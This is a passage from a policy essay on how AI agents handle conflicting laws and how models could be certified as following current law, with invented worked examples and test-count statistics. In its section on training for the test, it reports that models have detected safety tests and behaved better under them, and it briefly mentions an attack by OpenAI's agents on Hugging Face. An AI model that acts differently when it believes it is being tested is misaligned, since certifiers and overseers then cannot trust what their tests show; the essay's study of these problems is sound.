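The FTC (2026) used Colorado's AI law as its main example, claiming that the law appears to coerce companies into altering their models' output. Its proposal treats such state laws as preempted, or overridden by federal law, to the extent that they conflict with Section 5. American lawyers already use something like the distinction between differences and true conflicts. Federal law overrides a state law when nobody can obey both, and sometimes when the state law only obstructs a federal purpose. Arnold & Porter expects states to reply that anti-discrimination rules can coexist with honest disclosure.

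Noble and Tsukayama of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, object on principle, arguing in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* (2026) that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth. A practical objection is that models already give different answers to the same question, and the FTC has no test for telling an honest mistake from a deliberate distortion, according to PYMNTS's *The FTC Is Coming for AI’s Honesty Problem*. The proposal may still change, according to Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026), and PYMNTS reported that the agency had given no date for a final version.

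If the FTC adopts the proposal, a target that refers to current law could count as an undisclosed objective. The proposal doesn't make clear whether a general statement that a system's outputs comply with applicable law would be enough disclosure, a question Arnold & Porter raise. Notices inside the answer, like those OpenAI has promised for ChatGPT, look safer because the user sees them when the restriction applies.

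The theory in Ferguson's letter is harder to apply to spillover, because the fit depends on why the model refuses. The theory fits well if a model refuses to write an American's limerick about Xi Jinping because its developer expected complaints from Beijing, but much less well if the refusal is an accident of training that nobody chose.

#### Whether EU law really conflicts with this

EU law puts the opposite pressure on companies. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms and search engines to assess and reduce risks such as the spread of illegal content and harm to elections, and the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to reduce risks too. A company that does too little in Europe can be fined there, but if it extends its European measures to Americans, it risks action by the FTC.

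Most of these apparent conflicts can be resolved by following each country's law within that country. Suppose German law forbids an image of a Nazi symbol that American law allows. The company can withhold the image in Germany, with a notice, and produce it in the United States. The Digital Services Act supports this solution because it requires national authorities to limit the territorial reach of their removal orders to what is strictly necessary. European and American regulators should both prefer local variants in this case.

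In two situations, the company can't separate its users so easily. In the first, a national court in the EU might order the company to withhold a statement worldwide, as *Glawischnig-Piesczek* permits. Obeying would restrict American users under a foreign order. Notifying users would answer the charge of deception, but perhaps not Ferguson's second argument, that such a restriction is unfair even when disclosed. If an American court accepted that argument, the company couldn't comply with both laws.

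The other situation arises when a developer reduces a risk by retraining its only model. If it satisfies European regulators by training the model to give fewer discriminatory answers, Americans will get the same model. The FTC would object to this as deception, so disclosing the change should normally satisfy both sides. If it didn't, the developer could pay to maintain a separate American version. Anthropic's worldwide marking of Claude's output seems even safer, since it withholds nothing from Americans and the company has announced it.

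### Four rules for deciding

An agent needs a rule for requests that fall under two conflicting laws, even a crude one. The table applies four such rules to a difference between two states, an apparent conflict, and a true conflict. The entries are invented examples.

| Rule | Pills for the woman in Houston | German ban, user in Ohio | Texas order for records in California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the user's location | Doesn't place the order | Produces the image | Hands over the records, against Californian law |
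| Follow the strictest law | Doesn't place the order | Withholds the image, which risks an FTC complaint | No answer, since neither law is simply stricter |
| Refuse and explain | Explains both laws, leaves the order to her | Withholds the image needlessly | Disobeys Texas, whatever the explanation |
| Ask a human | Delays her, and may not settle the law | Wastes time | Lets a lawyer challenge the order in court |

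Applying the law of the user's location is the best default. It is easy to explain, it fits the idea that people should live under their own legislature's rules, and it turns most apparent conflicts into separate requests, each governed by one country's law. It fails when the law protects someone other than the user, as when a user requests a fake sexual image of somebody in another country.

Applying the strictest law everywhere lets the most restrictive legislature set the rules for everyone. This approach is attractive because it seems to remove all legal risk, but after Ferguson's letter it may not even be the cautious choice in the United States. It also can't resolve a true conflict, where one law requires what another forbids.

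Refusing with an explanation works well when the courts haven't settled whether an act is legal, provided the agent refuses only the doubtful step. A bare refusal would leave the woman in Houston less informed than a search engine would, so the agent should name the two laws, say that Texas and New York disagree, and set out what she can do herself.

#### When to ask a human

The terms of the earlier worked example show when asking is worthwhile. Helping is worth *b*, breaking the law costs *c*, and *p* is the probability that the act is illegal. If a human reviewer always knows the right answer, asking improves the average score by

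$$\text{gain}(p)=\begin{cases}(c-b)\,p & \text{if } p<b/c\\[2pt] b\,(1-p) & \text{if } p\ge b/c\end{cases}$$

In the upper case, the agent would otherwise have helped, and the reviewer prevents the offences. In the lower case, it would have declined, and the reviewer lets the lawful requests through. With *b* at 2, *c* at 10 and a cost of 0.5 for each review, asking the reviewer is worthwhile when *p* is between about 6% and 75%. Outside that range, the agent is sure enough that it should decide by itself.

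The calculation assumes that the reviewer knows the answer, but nobody yet knows which state's law governs abortion pills sent across state lines. A lawyer could only estimate the company's risk. The US drug regulator has approved mifepristone, the main abortion pill, only up to ten weeks of pregnancy, so a woman in her tenth week could lose the option if review took several days. Review also means that an employee reads her request and the company keeps a record of it, which a court in Texas might later demand.

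Human time is better spent on true conflicts because they should be rare, the stakes for the company are high, and a lawyer can do things that an agent can't, such as asking a court to narrow its order.

### Who should choose the rule

Ideally, a legislature or court with authority over both states would decide which state's law governs a prescription. For Texas and New York, that means Congress or the U.S. Supreme Court. The federal courts can also decide whether the FTC Act overrides Colorado's law. No court has authority over both the United States and the EU, so resolving a conflict between their laws would take a treaty or an informal understanding between regulators.

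A single state's legislature is poorly placed to decide which of two conflicting laws applies. Texas has decided this in its own favour for its own courts, and shield states have decided the opposite. An agent that accepted each legislature's claim about how far its law reaches would still face the same conflict.

Users know their own situation best, but if they could choose which law applied, they would usually choose the one that allows the request, and other people may bear the consequences. For example, the Houston woman is exempt from HB 7, but the doctor who fills her order could owe $100,000. It is reasonable to let users correct a wrong location, but much less reasonable to let them choose a jurisdiction.

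The companies therefore have to decide, at least until the courts rule. The deployer usually knows more than the developer about the business, the states it serves and the lawsuits it can afford, so it should be able to stop its agent from taking a legally doubtful action. It has a weaker claim to stop the agent from explaining the law, because an explanation is lawful in both states and the woman may have nowhere else to ask. The developer could write this distinction between acting and explaining into its model specification and publish it, so that people in Houston and New York can see which rule the agent follows and object to it.

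## Who can certify that a model matches current law

A developer can publish the rule it wants its agent to follow, but a reader can't tell from the document whether the agent follows it. Certification would help, because a body other than the developer would state that a given model meets a stated requirement on a stated date. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have certified that a general-purpose model complies with the law of a particular place. Some institutions can test models and others can say what the law means, but few can do both.

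### What a certificate would have to name

A certificate reading only "This model complies with the law" would be useless, because nobody could check it. Suppose an independent tester had examined the Omaha clinic's model in May 2023, just before Nebraska's abortion limit changed. The entries below are invented.

| Item | Entry in the clinic's certificate |
|---|---|
| Model version | Version 4.1, with the system prompt, filter and statute database of 15 May |
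| Jurisdiction | Nebraska |
| Area of law | Limits on abortion |
| Date | Law in force on Monday 22 May 2023 |
| Conduct tested | Booking appointments, and stating the limit when asked |
| Tolerated error | Under 1% unlawful bookings and under 1% needless refusals, each with 95% confidence |

The version has to include the system prompt, the filter and the database as well as the weights, since the clinic could change the system's behavior by editing any of them. The date refers to the law the system was tested against, not the day of the test, because a model giving the same answers would have matched Nebraska law on Monday and broken it on Tuesday.

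A certificate needs to limit both unlawful bookings and refusals of lawful ones, because a model that refused every booking would pass a test that counted only unlawful bookings.

Certification must allow for some error because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. Kolt and colleagues suggest testing at different temperatures (the setting that controls this variation) and with different tools, since an agent may comply with the law only when it can search a legal database.

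The certificate does not cover the model's preferences. A model can obey a limit without preferring it, and its measured preferences may predict its behaviour poorly, so the tester has no reason to compute the model's utilities.

### Audits of a company's procedures

Most current laws instead require an audit of how a company manages safety risks. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, as the first state law to require an independent audit every year. It applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must hire an outside auditor from 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first meet these conditions, whichever is later.

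The auditor checks whether the company complies with a single section of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. That section requires the company to write, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls. A company that skips the audit can face a penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million if it has broken the law before.

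Suppose the company behind the clinic's model has an excellent plan for detecting dangerous biological capabilities and follows it fully. The auditor would report that the company had complied, even though the model could still book an unlawful abortion.

The Illinois law mentions some ordinary crimes, because a catastrophic risk can involve a model doing something that would be theft or assault if a human did it. But an agent that stole $500 from each of 1,000 people would cause only $500,000 of damage, far below the threshold. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* points out that the frontier laws in California and New York are similarly narrow.

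California considered certifying AI models before it settled for audits. An early version of SB 813, summarised in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have let the attorney general designate private bodies for three years at a time. These bodies could have certified AI models and decertified those that no longer met the requirements. If a certified model injured someone, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the claimant showed otherwise.

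According to the California State Assembly, a later version of the bill would have directed a state commission to write minimum standards on whether a model "meets applicable California legal requirements". That is close to the certificate in the table, at least for one state. Neither idea is in the law that the governor signed on 9 September 2026.

If the certificates had covered legal rules, the lost presumption could have favoured a developer whose model followed outdated law, because it depended on whether the model held a certificate at the time of the injury. Suppose a tester certified a model in April, the law changed in May, and in June the model hurt someone by following the old rule. The developer would still have started with the presumption in its favour, even though the tester had checked the model against the old law.

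### The candidates

#### The developer

A developer can't certify its own model in the sense used here, but every other possible certifier depends on the developer. The developer knows which version is live and can test a new rule before it takes effect. Outsiders often can't see the instructions a product runs on, so Kolt and colleagues propose giving outside researchers a right to examine the model specification and system prompt actually in use, with trade secrets removed if necessary.

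The obvious weakness of self-certification is that the developer profits from a good result. Illinois bans materially false statements about a large developer's compliance with its own risk plan, but the ban would not cover a false claim that a clinic's assistant follows abortion law. The Federal Trade Commission could treat such a claim as deceptive, but only after someone discovered it was false.

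#### Private auditors

Under SB 813 as enacted, California's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The law defines an AI audit as one that assesses the "internal controls, processes, or systems" a company needs in order to comply with state law (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). This ties the audit more closely to the law than in Illinois. An auditor might, for example, check whether the developer has a working procedure for noticing new statutes, though a good procedure doesn't guarantee that the model's answers are lawful.

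The California State Senate calls the framework voluntary, and no company has to hire one of these auditors. Under SB 813, the state does not endorse any AI system. If someone sues over harm from a model, an audit is relevant evidence but doesn't decide the case. The bill does require the agency to regularly revise its criteria to reflect changes in state law.

From 1 January 2029, a companion law, AB 1405, will require anyone who sells or conducts such an audit in California to register with the state. The auditor must also sign and date a report giving the audit's scope, results and limitations, including any gaps in the access the company allowed, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). An auditor could turn this report into a certificate by adding the exact model version, the date of the law and the tolerated error.

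The main objection to private auditors is that the companies they judge choose and pay them. Illinois forbids an auditor and a developer from holding a financial interest in each other or tying the audit fee to the result. AB 1405 bars auditors from reviewing their own work and from assigning anyone to an audit who held a relevant job at the company in the previous 12 months. An earlier version also barred an auditor from taking a job with the company for 12 months after an audit. The final law bans seeking or accepting one only during the audit, so an auditor can apply as soon as it ends.

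Testing can also be too expensive for outsiders to do without the company's help. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, used about $400,000 of computing credits to investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. OpenAI supplied the credits free, and METR used a model from the same family that had taken part in the attack, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article republished by the California State Senate. A company that dislikes a tester's report can decline to pay for the next one, although OpenAI's support doesn't show that METR's findings were biased.

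A shared fund would remove much of this pressure. Levi and colleagues note that Illinois can already charge large developers proportionate fees to cover the cost of administering its law. A legislature could pay testers from a similar fund and assign them to companies at random. The industry would still bear the cost, but no company could choose a lenient tester or threaten to drop a strict one.

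#### The European Commission

The European Commission has stronger powers than any private auditor. Article 92 of the AI Act, which applies from 2 August 2026 according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*, lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model directly. The office can appoint independent experts and request access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code (European Commission, *Article 92*). Providers that refuse access face fines, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The Act caps these fines at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

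The Commission has since adopted detailed rules for evaluations and fines, published on EUR-Lex. Under the draft rules, the Commission could demand model weights and access to the hosting infrastructure, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*. With that access, an evaluator could examine the system prompt and filters together with the model, as the clinic's certificate would require.

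However, the Commission can use this power on only two grounds, according to RGPD's *Article 92*. It can check whether a provider is meeting its obligations "under this Regulation" when the documents the provider has supplied aren't enough, and it can investigate systemic risks across the EU. The first ground covers duties under the AI Act, not German defamation law or Irish abortion law. The Act does require providers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, so an evaluation could touch on copyright, but the Commission would look at the policy more than at individual answers.

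An evaluation is also a step towards enforcement. A provider can't claim to have passed if the Commission has never examined its model, and Article 92 doesn't provide for a certificate when the evaluators find nothing wrong.

#### China's regulator

China comes closest to testing a model's answers against legal rules before release. A technical standard from February 2024, which later became the basis for a national one, set pass marks for the security assessment that AI services offered to the public must undergo. The tester draws at least 1,000 questions at random from a bank covering 31 risks, which range from inciting subversion to discrimination and invasion of privacy. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. In further samples of at least 300 questions each, the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. Officials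 of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, also put questions to models before approving them.

Some of this design would suit the clinic's certificate. It sets a fixed number of tests, tests models on their actual answers, and limits needless refusals as well as forbidden content. But the 90% pass mark is weak, because a model that just passes, with 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000, could have a true failure rate of nearly 12%, allowing for chance at 95% confidence.

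The greater objection is that a model might fail for producing political speech that human-rights law protects. Many of the questions concern such speech, and to pass, a model might need to give the kinds of refusals and false answers that Pan and Xu recorded on Chinese politics. A state that both writes the test and decides whether a model may be released can use certification to censor.

#### US federal purchasing rules

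The US government sets a standard for the language models it buys. An executive order of July 2025 requires federal agencies to buy only models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Truth-seeking means prioritizing historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and admitting uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies how to put these principles into contracts. A supplier can show compliance largely through documents, without handing over its model's weights. If the supplier breaks the terms, the agency can end the contract and charge it for removing the system.

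These rules don't test whether a model follows statutes. A model could answer every question about Nebraska law correctly and still fail if an agency thought it favoured diversity policies, which the order gives as an example of ideological dogma. A new president could also replace the order without a vote in Congress. The order covers only government purchases, but a company with one worldwide model might change that model for everybody to keep a federal contract.

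A certificate can avoid most of the political danger by covering a model's actions but not its opinions. For example, a tester can count how many unlawful clinic bookings a model makes without grading what it says about abortion. This doesn't work for laws such as defamation, where the model's answer may itself be the offence. For those laws, the tester could publish the questions and grades afterwards so that outsiders could see whether criticism of a government had counted as a failure. Kolt and colleagues accept that free speech protections, including the First Amendment in the United States, would limit any requirement to prove that a model complies with the law.

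#### Courts

Courts can settle what a law means, which none of these bodies can do. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) counts the courts' ability to do this among law's advantages over ethics as a guide for AI. But a court normally needs a dispute before it can rule, and US federal courts don't give advisory opinions. Courts also rule on particular events. If a court ruled that the clinic's model had unlawfully booked one patient, the ruling would not establish how often the model did this or whether the next version would do it too.

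The threat of being sued might make developers test more carefully, but scholars at the workshop disagreed about how well that would work. Some pointed out that developers carry insurance, so liability improves conduct only if insurers can price the risk accurately or help to reduce it. Insurers seem to have done neither in cybersecurity.

Courts make the final decision about what a law means, so a certifier may have to grade answers to questions that no court has decided. LB574 defines a medical emergency, but doctors and lawyers can disagree about whether a particular patient's condition meets the definition. A tester who marked the model wrong for booking a patient at 15 weeks with a worsening condition might be guessing at a future ruling. If the guess were wrong, certification would give the developer a reason to train the model to misapply the law.

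The tester can avoid this by certifying only settled questions and listing the ones left out. For the request from Houston, the certificate could cover whether the agent explains Texas and New York law accurately, but not whether it may place the order. It could also cover whether the agent recognises that the second question is unsettled. A certificate with many exclusions will disappoint a clinic that wants a yes or no, but the clinic can see from the exclusions where it needs a lawyer.

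### Proposals for licensed certifiers

Kolt and colleagues propose requiring some AI systems to be certified before deployment in high-risk domains. A government body or a government-approved private one would evaluate how well the system complies with the law, before and after release. They cite no country that has adopted this proposal.

They also suggest safety cases for legal compliance. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The clinic's developer might claim that its system books unlawful abortions in fewer than 1% of relevant requests, and would support this with test results, the filter's record and an explicit assumption that someone updates the statute database within a day of any change. A reviewer could challenge each part separately. When a legislature changes the limit, the reviewer could also see which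 part no longer holds, which is harder with only a test score.

Kolt and colleagues cite Hadfield and Clark (2023) on the approval of private certifiers. *Regulatory Markets* sets out a fuller scheme, in which the government would choose an outcome, such as a maximum rate of unlawful bookings, and license private regulators that showed they could achieve it. Companies would have to buy regulation from one of them. The regulators would compete to develop better and cheaper methods, while the government checked their results and took away the licences of those that failed.

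Competition between regulators could suit a field where the law changes often. A licence could require new tests within 30 days of any change in a statute, and a regulator that found a quicker way to write the tests would win customers. But companies might prefer whichever regulator was easiest to satisfy. Issuers of securities pay credit-rating agencies for their ratings, and the agencies gave high ratings to many mortgage securities that collapsed in the 2008 financial crisis.

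Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to catch lenient regulators. That seems right, but the government would have to test some models itself to do this, so it would still need the expertise it had hoped to find in the private sector. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which such a scheme would regulate, and Hadfield is one of Kolt's co-authors.

An early version of California's SB 813 had much in common with this plan, including approved private bodies that could lose their status. The enacted law keeps the approved bodies but doesn't require any company to use them, and Hadfield and Clark's market depends on that requirement.

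### How many tests a certificate needs

If a model fails on a fraction *q* of a certain kind of request, it gets through *n* independent tests without a failure with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a clean result leaves plausible:

$$(1-q)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q = 1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

After 300 tests without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. If the rate were 1% or more, 300 tests would all pass less than one time in 20.

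Requiring zero failures often rejects good models. A model with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the permitted level, would pass 300 tests without a failure only 22% of the time. Even a model that fails once in 1,000 requests would be rejected about a quarter of the time. The tester can allow a few failures if it runs more tests.

| Failures found | Tests needed to support "under 1%" |
|---|---|
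| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |

The tester has to choose the number of questions in advance. If a developer can keep trying new sets of 300 questions until the model gets through one without a failure, a model that fails 1% of the time has about a 40% chance of passing within ten attempts. A certificate should therefore record every attempt, including the failed ones.

The tests also have to be independent. Suppose the tester writes 30 situations and words each in ten ways. If the model gets all ten wordings of a situation right or all ten wrong, the 300 tests provide no more information than 30 would, and the result supports only an error rate "under 10%". The questions should resemble real requests, because a model that handles textbook cases may fail when a hurried receptionist leaves out half the facts.

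#### Fifty jurisdictions and ten areas of law

A model's test results on Nebraska abortion law are no evidence about whether it matches Iowa tax law. A developer that wanted certificates for 50 jurisdictions and ten areas of law would therefore have to test 500 combinations separately. At 300 tests each, every version of the model would need 150,000 tests for unlawful help, or 300,000 if the developer also tested for needless refusals.

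With 500 combinations, some results will be wrong by chance. If the model's true failure rate were 1% in every combination, about 25 of them would still pass all 300 tests. A tester could reduce these chance passes by requiring 99% confidence, which takes about 460 tests per combination without a failure.

A computer can manage 150,000 questions, but grading the answers is harder. A human reviewer who spent two minutes on each answer would need 5,000 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work. Automatic graders are faster but may not be accurate enough. In the Oversight Board's study of political speech, they agreed with human reviewers 97% of the time. A grader that is wrong in 3% of cases can't establish on its own that a model is wrong in fewer than 1%. People could check every answer the grader marks as a failure, but they would also have to sample the passes to find failures it missed.

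These numbers are a reason to keep certificates narrow. The clinic needs a certificate for only one jurisdiction and one area of law, so 600 tests would cover both kinds of error, and a nurse and a lawyer could read all the answers in a few days.

#### Training for the test

A developer that knows the test questions can train its model to answer them correctly. The model might then decline a 15-week booking when the request is worded exactly as in the test, but accept the same booking from a real receptionist. Kolt and colleagues expect developers to have an incentive to game measures of legal compliance, and cite research in which models detected that they were undergoing a safety test. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, its certificate wouldn't describe how it ordinarily behaves.

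Testers can make memorising harder by keeping their questions secret and replacing them after each use. Asking the same question under different laws also catches a model that has only learned "decline at 15 weeks". Kolt and colleagues recommend expert human review to find what broad benchmarks miss, and studies of how deployed systems behave in real use.

Checking real use gives the best protection, because a developer can't easily train for it without making the model comply in practice. Each month, the tester could draw 300 bookings at random from the clinic's records, with patients' names removed, and check whether each was lawful when the model made it. This puts patients' privacy at risk, particularly for abortion, where a hostile court might demand the records. It also finds unlawful bookings only after they are made, so it can't replace testing before release.

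### Which results expire

When a legislature changes one statute, most of the 150,000 results remain valid. Nebraska's new limit affects one combination of jurisdiction and area of law, so only 300 results need review. Within those 300, the correct answer changes only where the old and new limits lead to different answers. It stays the same for a booking at 8 weeks, which was lawful under both limits, and for one at 25 weeks, which was unlawful under both unless an exception applied.

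If the model hasn't changed and doesn't look up the law, the tester can grade its recorded answers against the new legal limit without asking the questions again. A model that searches a database may answer differently once the database changes, so the tester has to rerun its tests.

The old result is still evidence that the model matched Nebraska law on 22 May 2023, which could matter if a patient or a prosecutor asked about a booking from that day.

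Retraining the model to follow the new limit has a much wider effect, because changing the weights can change the model's behavior anywhere. The table assumes 300 tests for each combination and one kind of error.

| What changes | Results that expire |
|---|---|
| One statute, model unchanged | Up to 300 |
| A court ruling on the same area of law in all 50 jurisdictions | Up to 15,000 |
| A filter that acts only on Nebraska bookings | 300, plus a check for effects elsewhere |
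| The model's weights | All 150,000 |

This is another reason to keep the content of particular laws out of the model's weights. A developer has to renew a few hundred results if it responds to a new statute with a local filter, but loses all of them if it retrains the model.

A tester could check a retrained model with less work by asking six questions in each of the 499 combinations that the new law didn't affect, or about 3,000 in all. If retraining had made the model wrong half the time in one combination, the tester would catch the problem 98% of the time. If it had made the model wrong only 5% of the time, the tester would miss the problem nearly three times out of four. A check this small can justify keeping the old certificates for a few weeks during full testing, but not renewing them.

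The more a certificate covers, the sooner part of it goes out of date. If each of the 50 jurisdictions changes one relevant rule a year, a single certificate for all of them will be fully current for about a week on average. Separate certificates work better, with each lapsing on the day a change in its own area of law takes effect. The tester can prepare the replacement during the notice period to shorten any gap in the clinic's certification caused by the update lag.

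Nebraska gave one day of notice. A computer could have tested the clinic's model on 300 new questions in that time, but someone would first have had to settle the disputed start date and write the correct answers.
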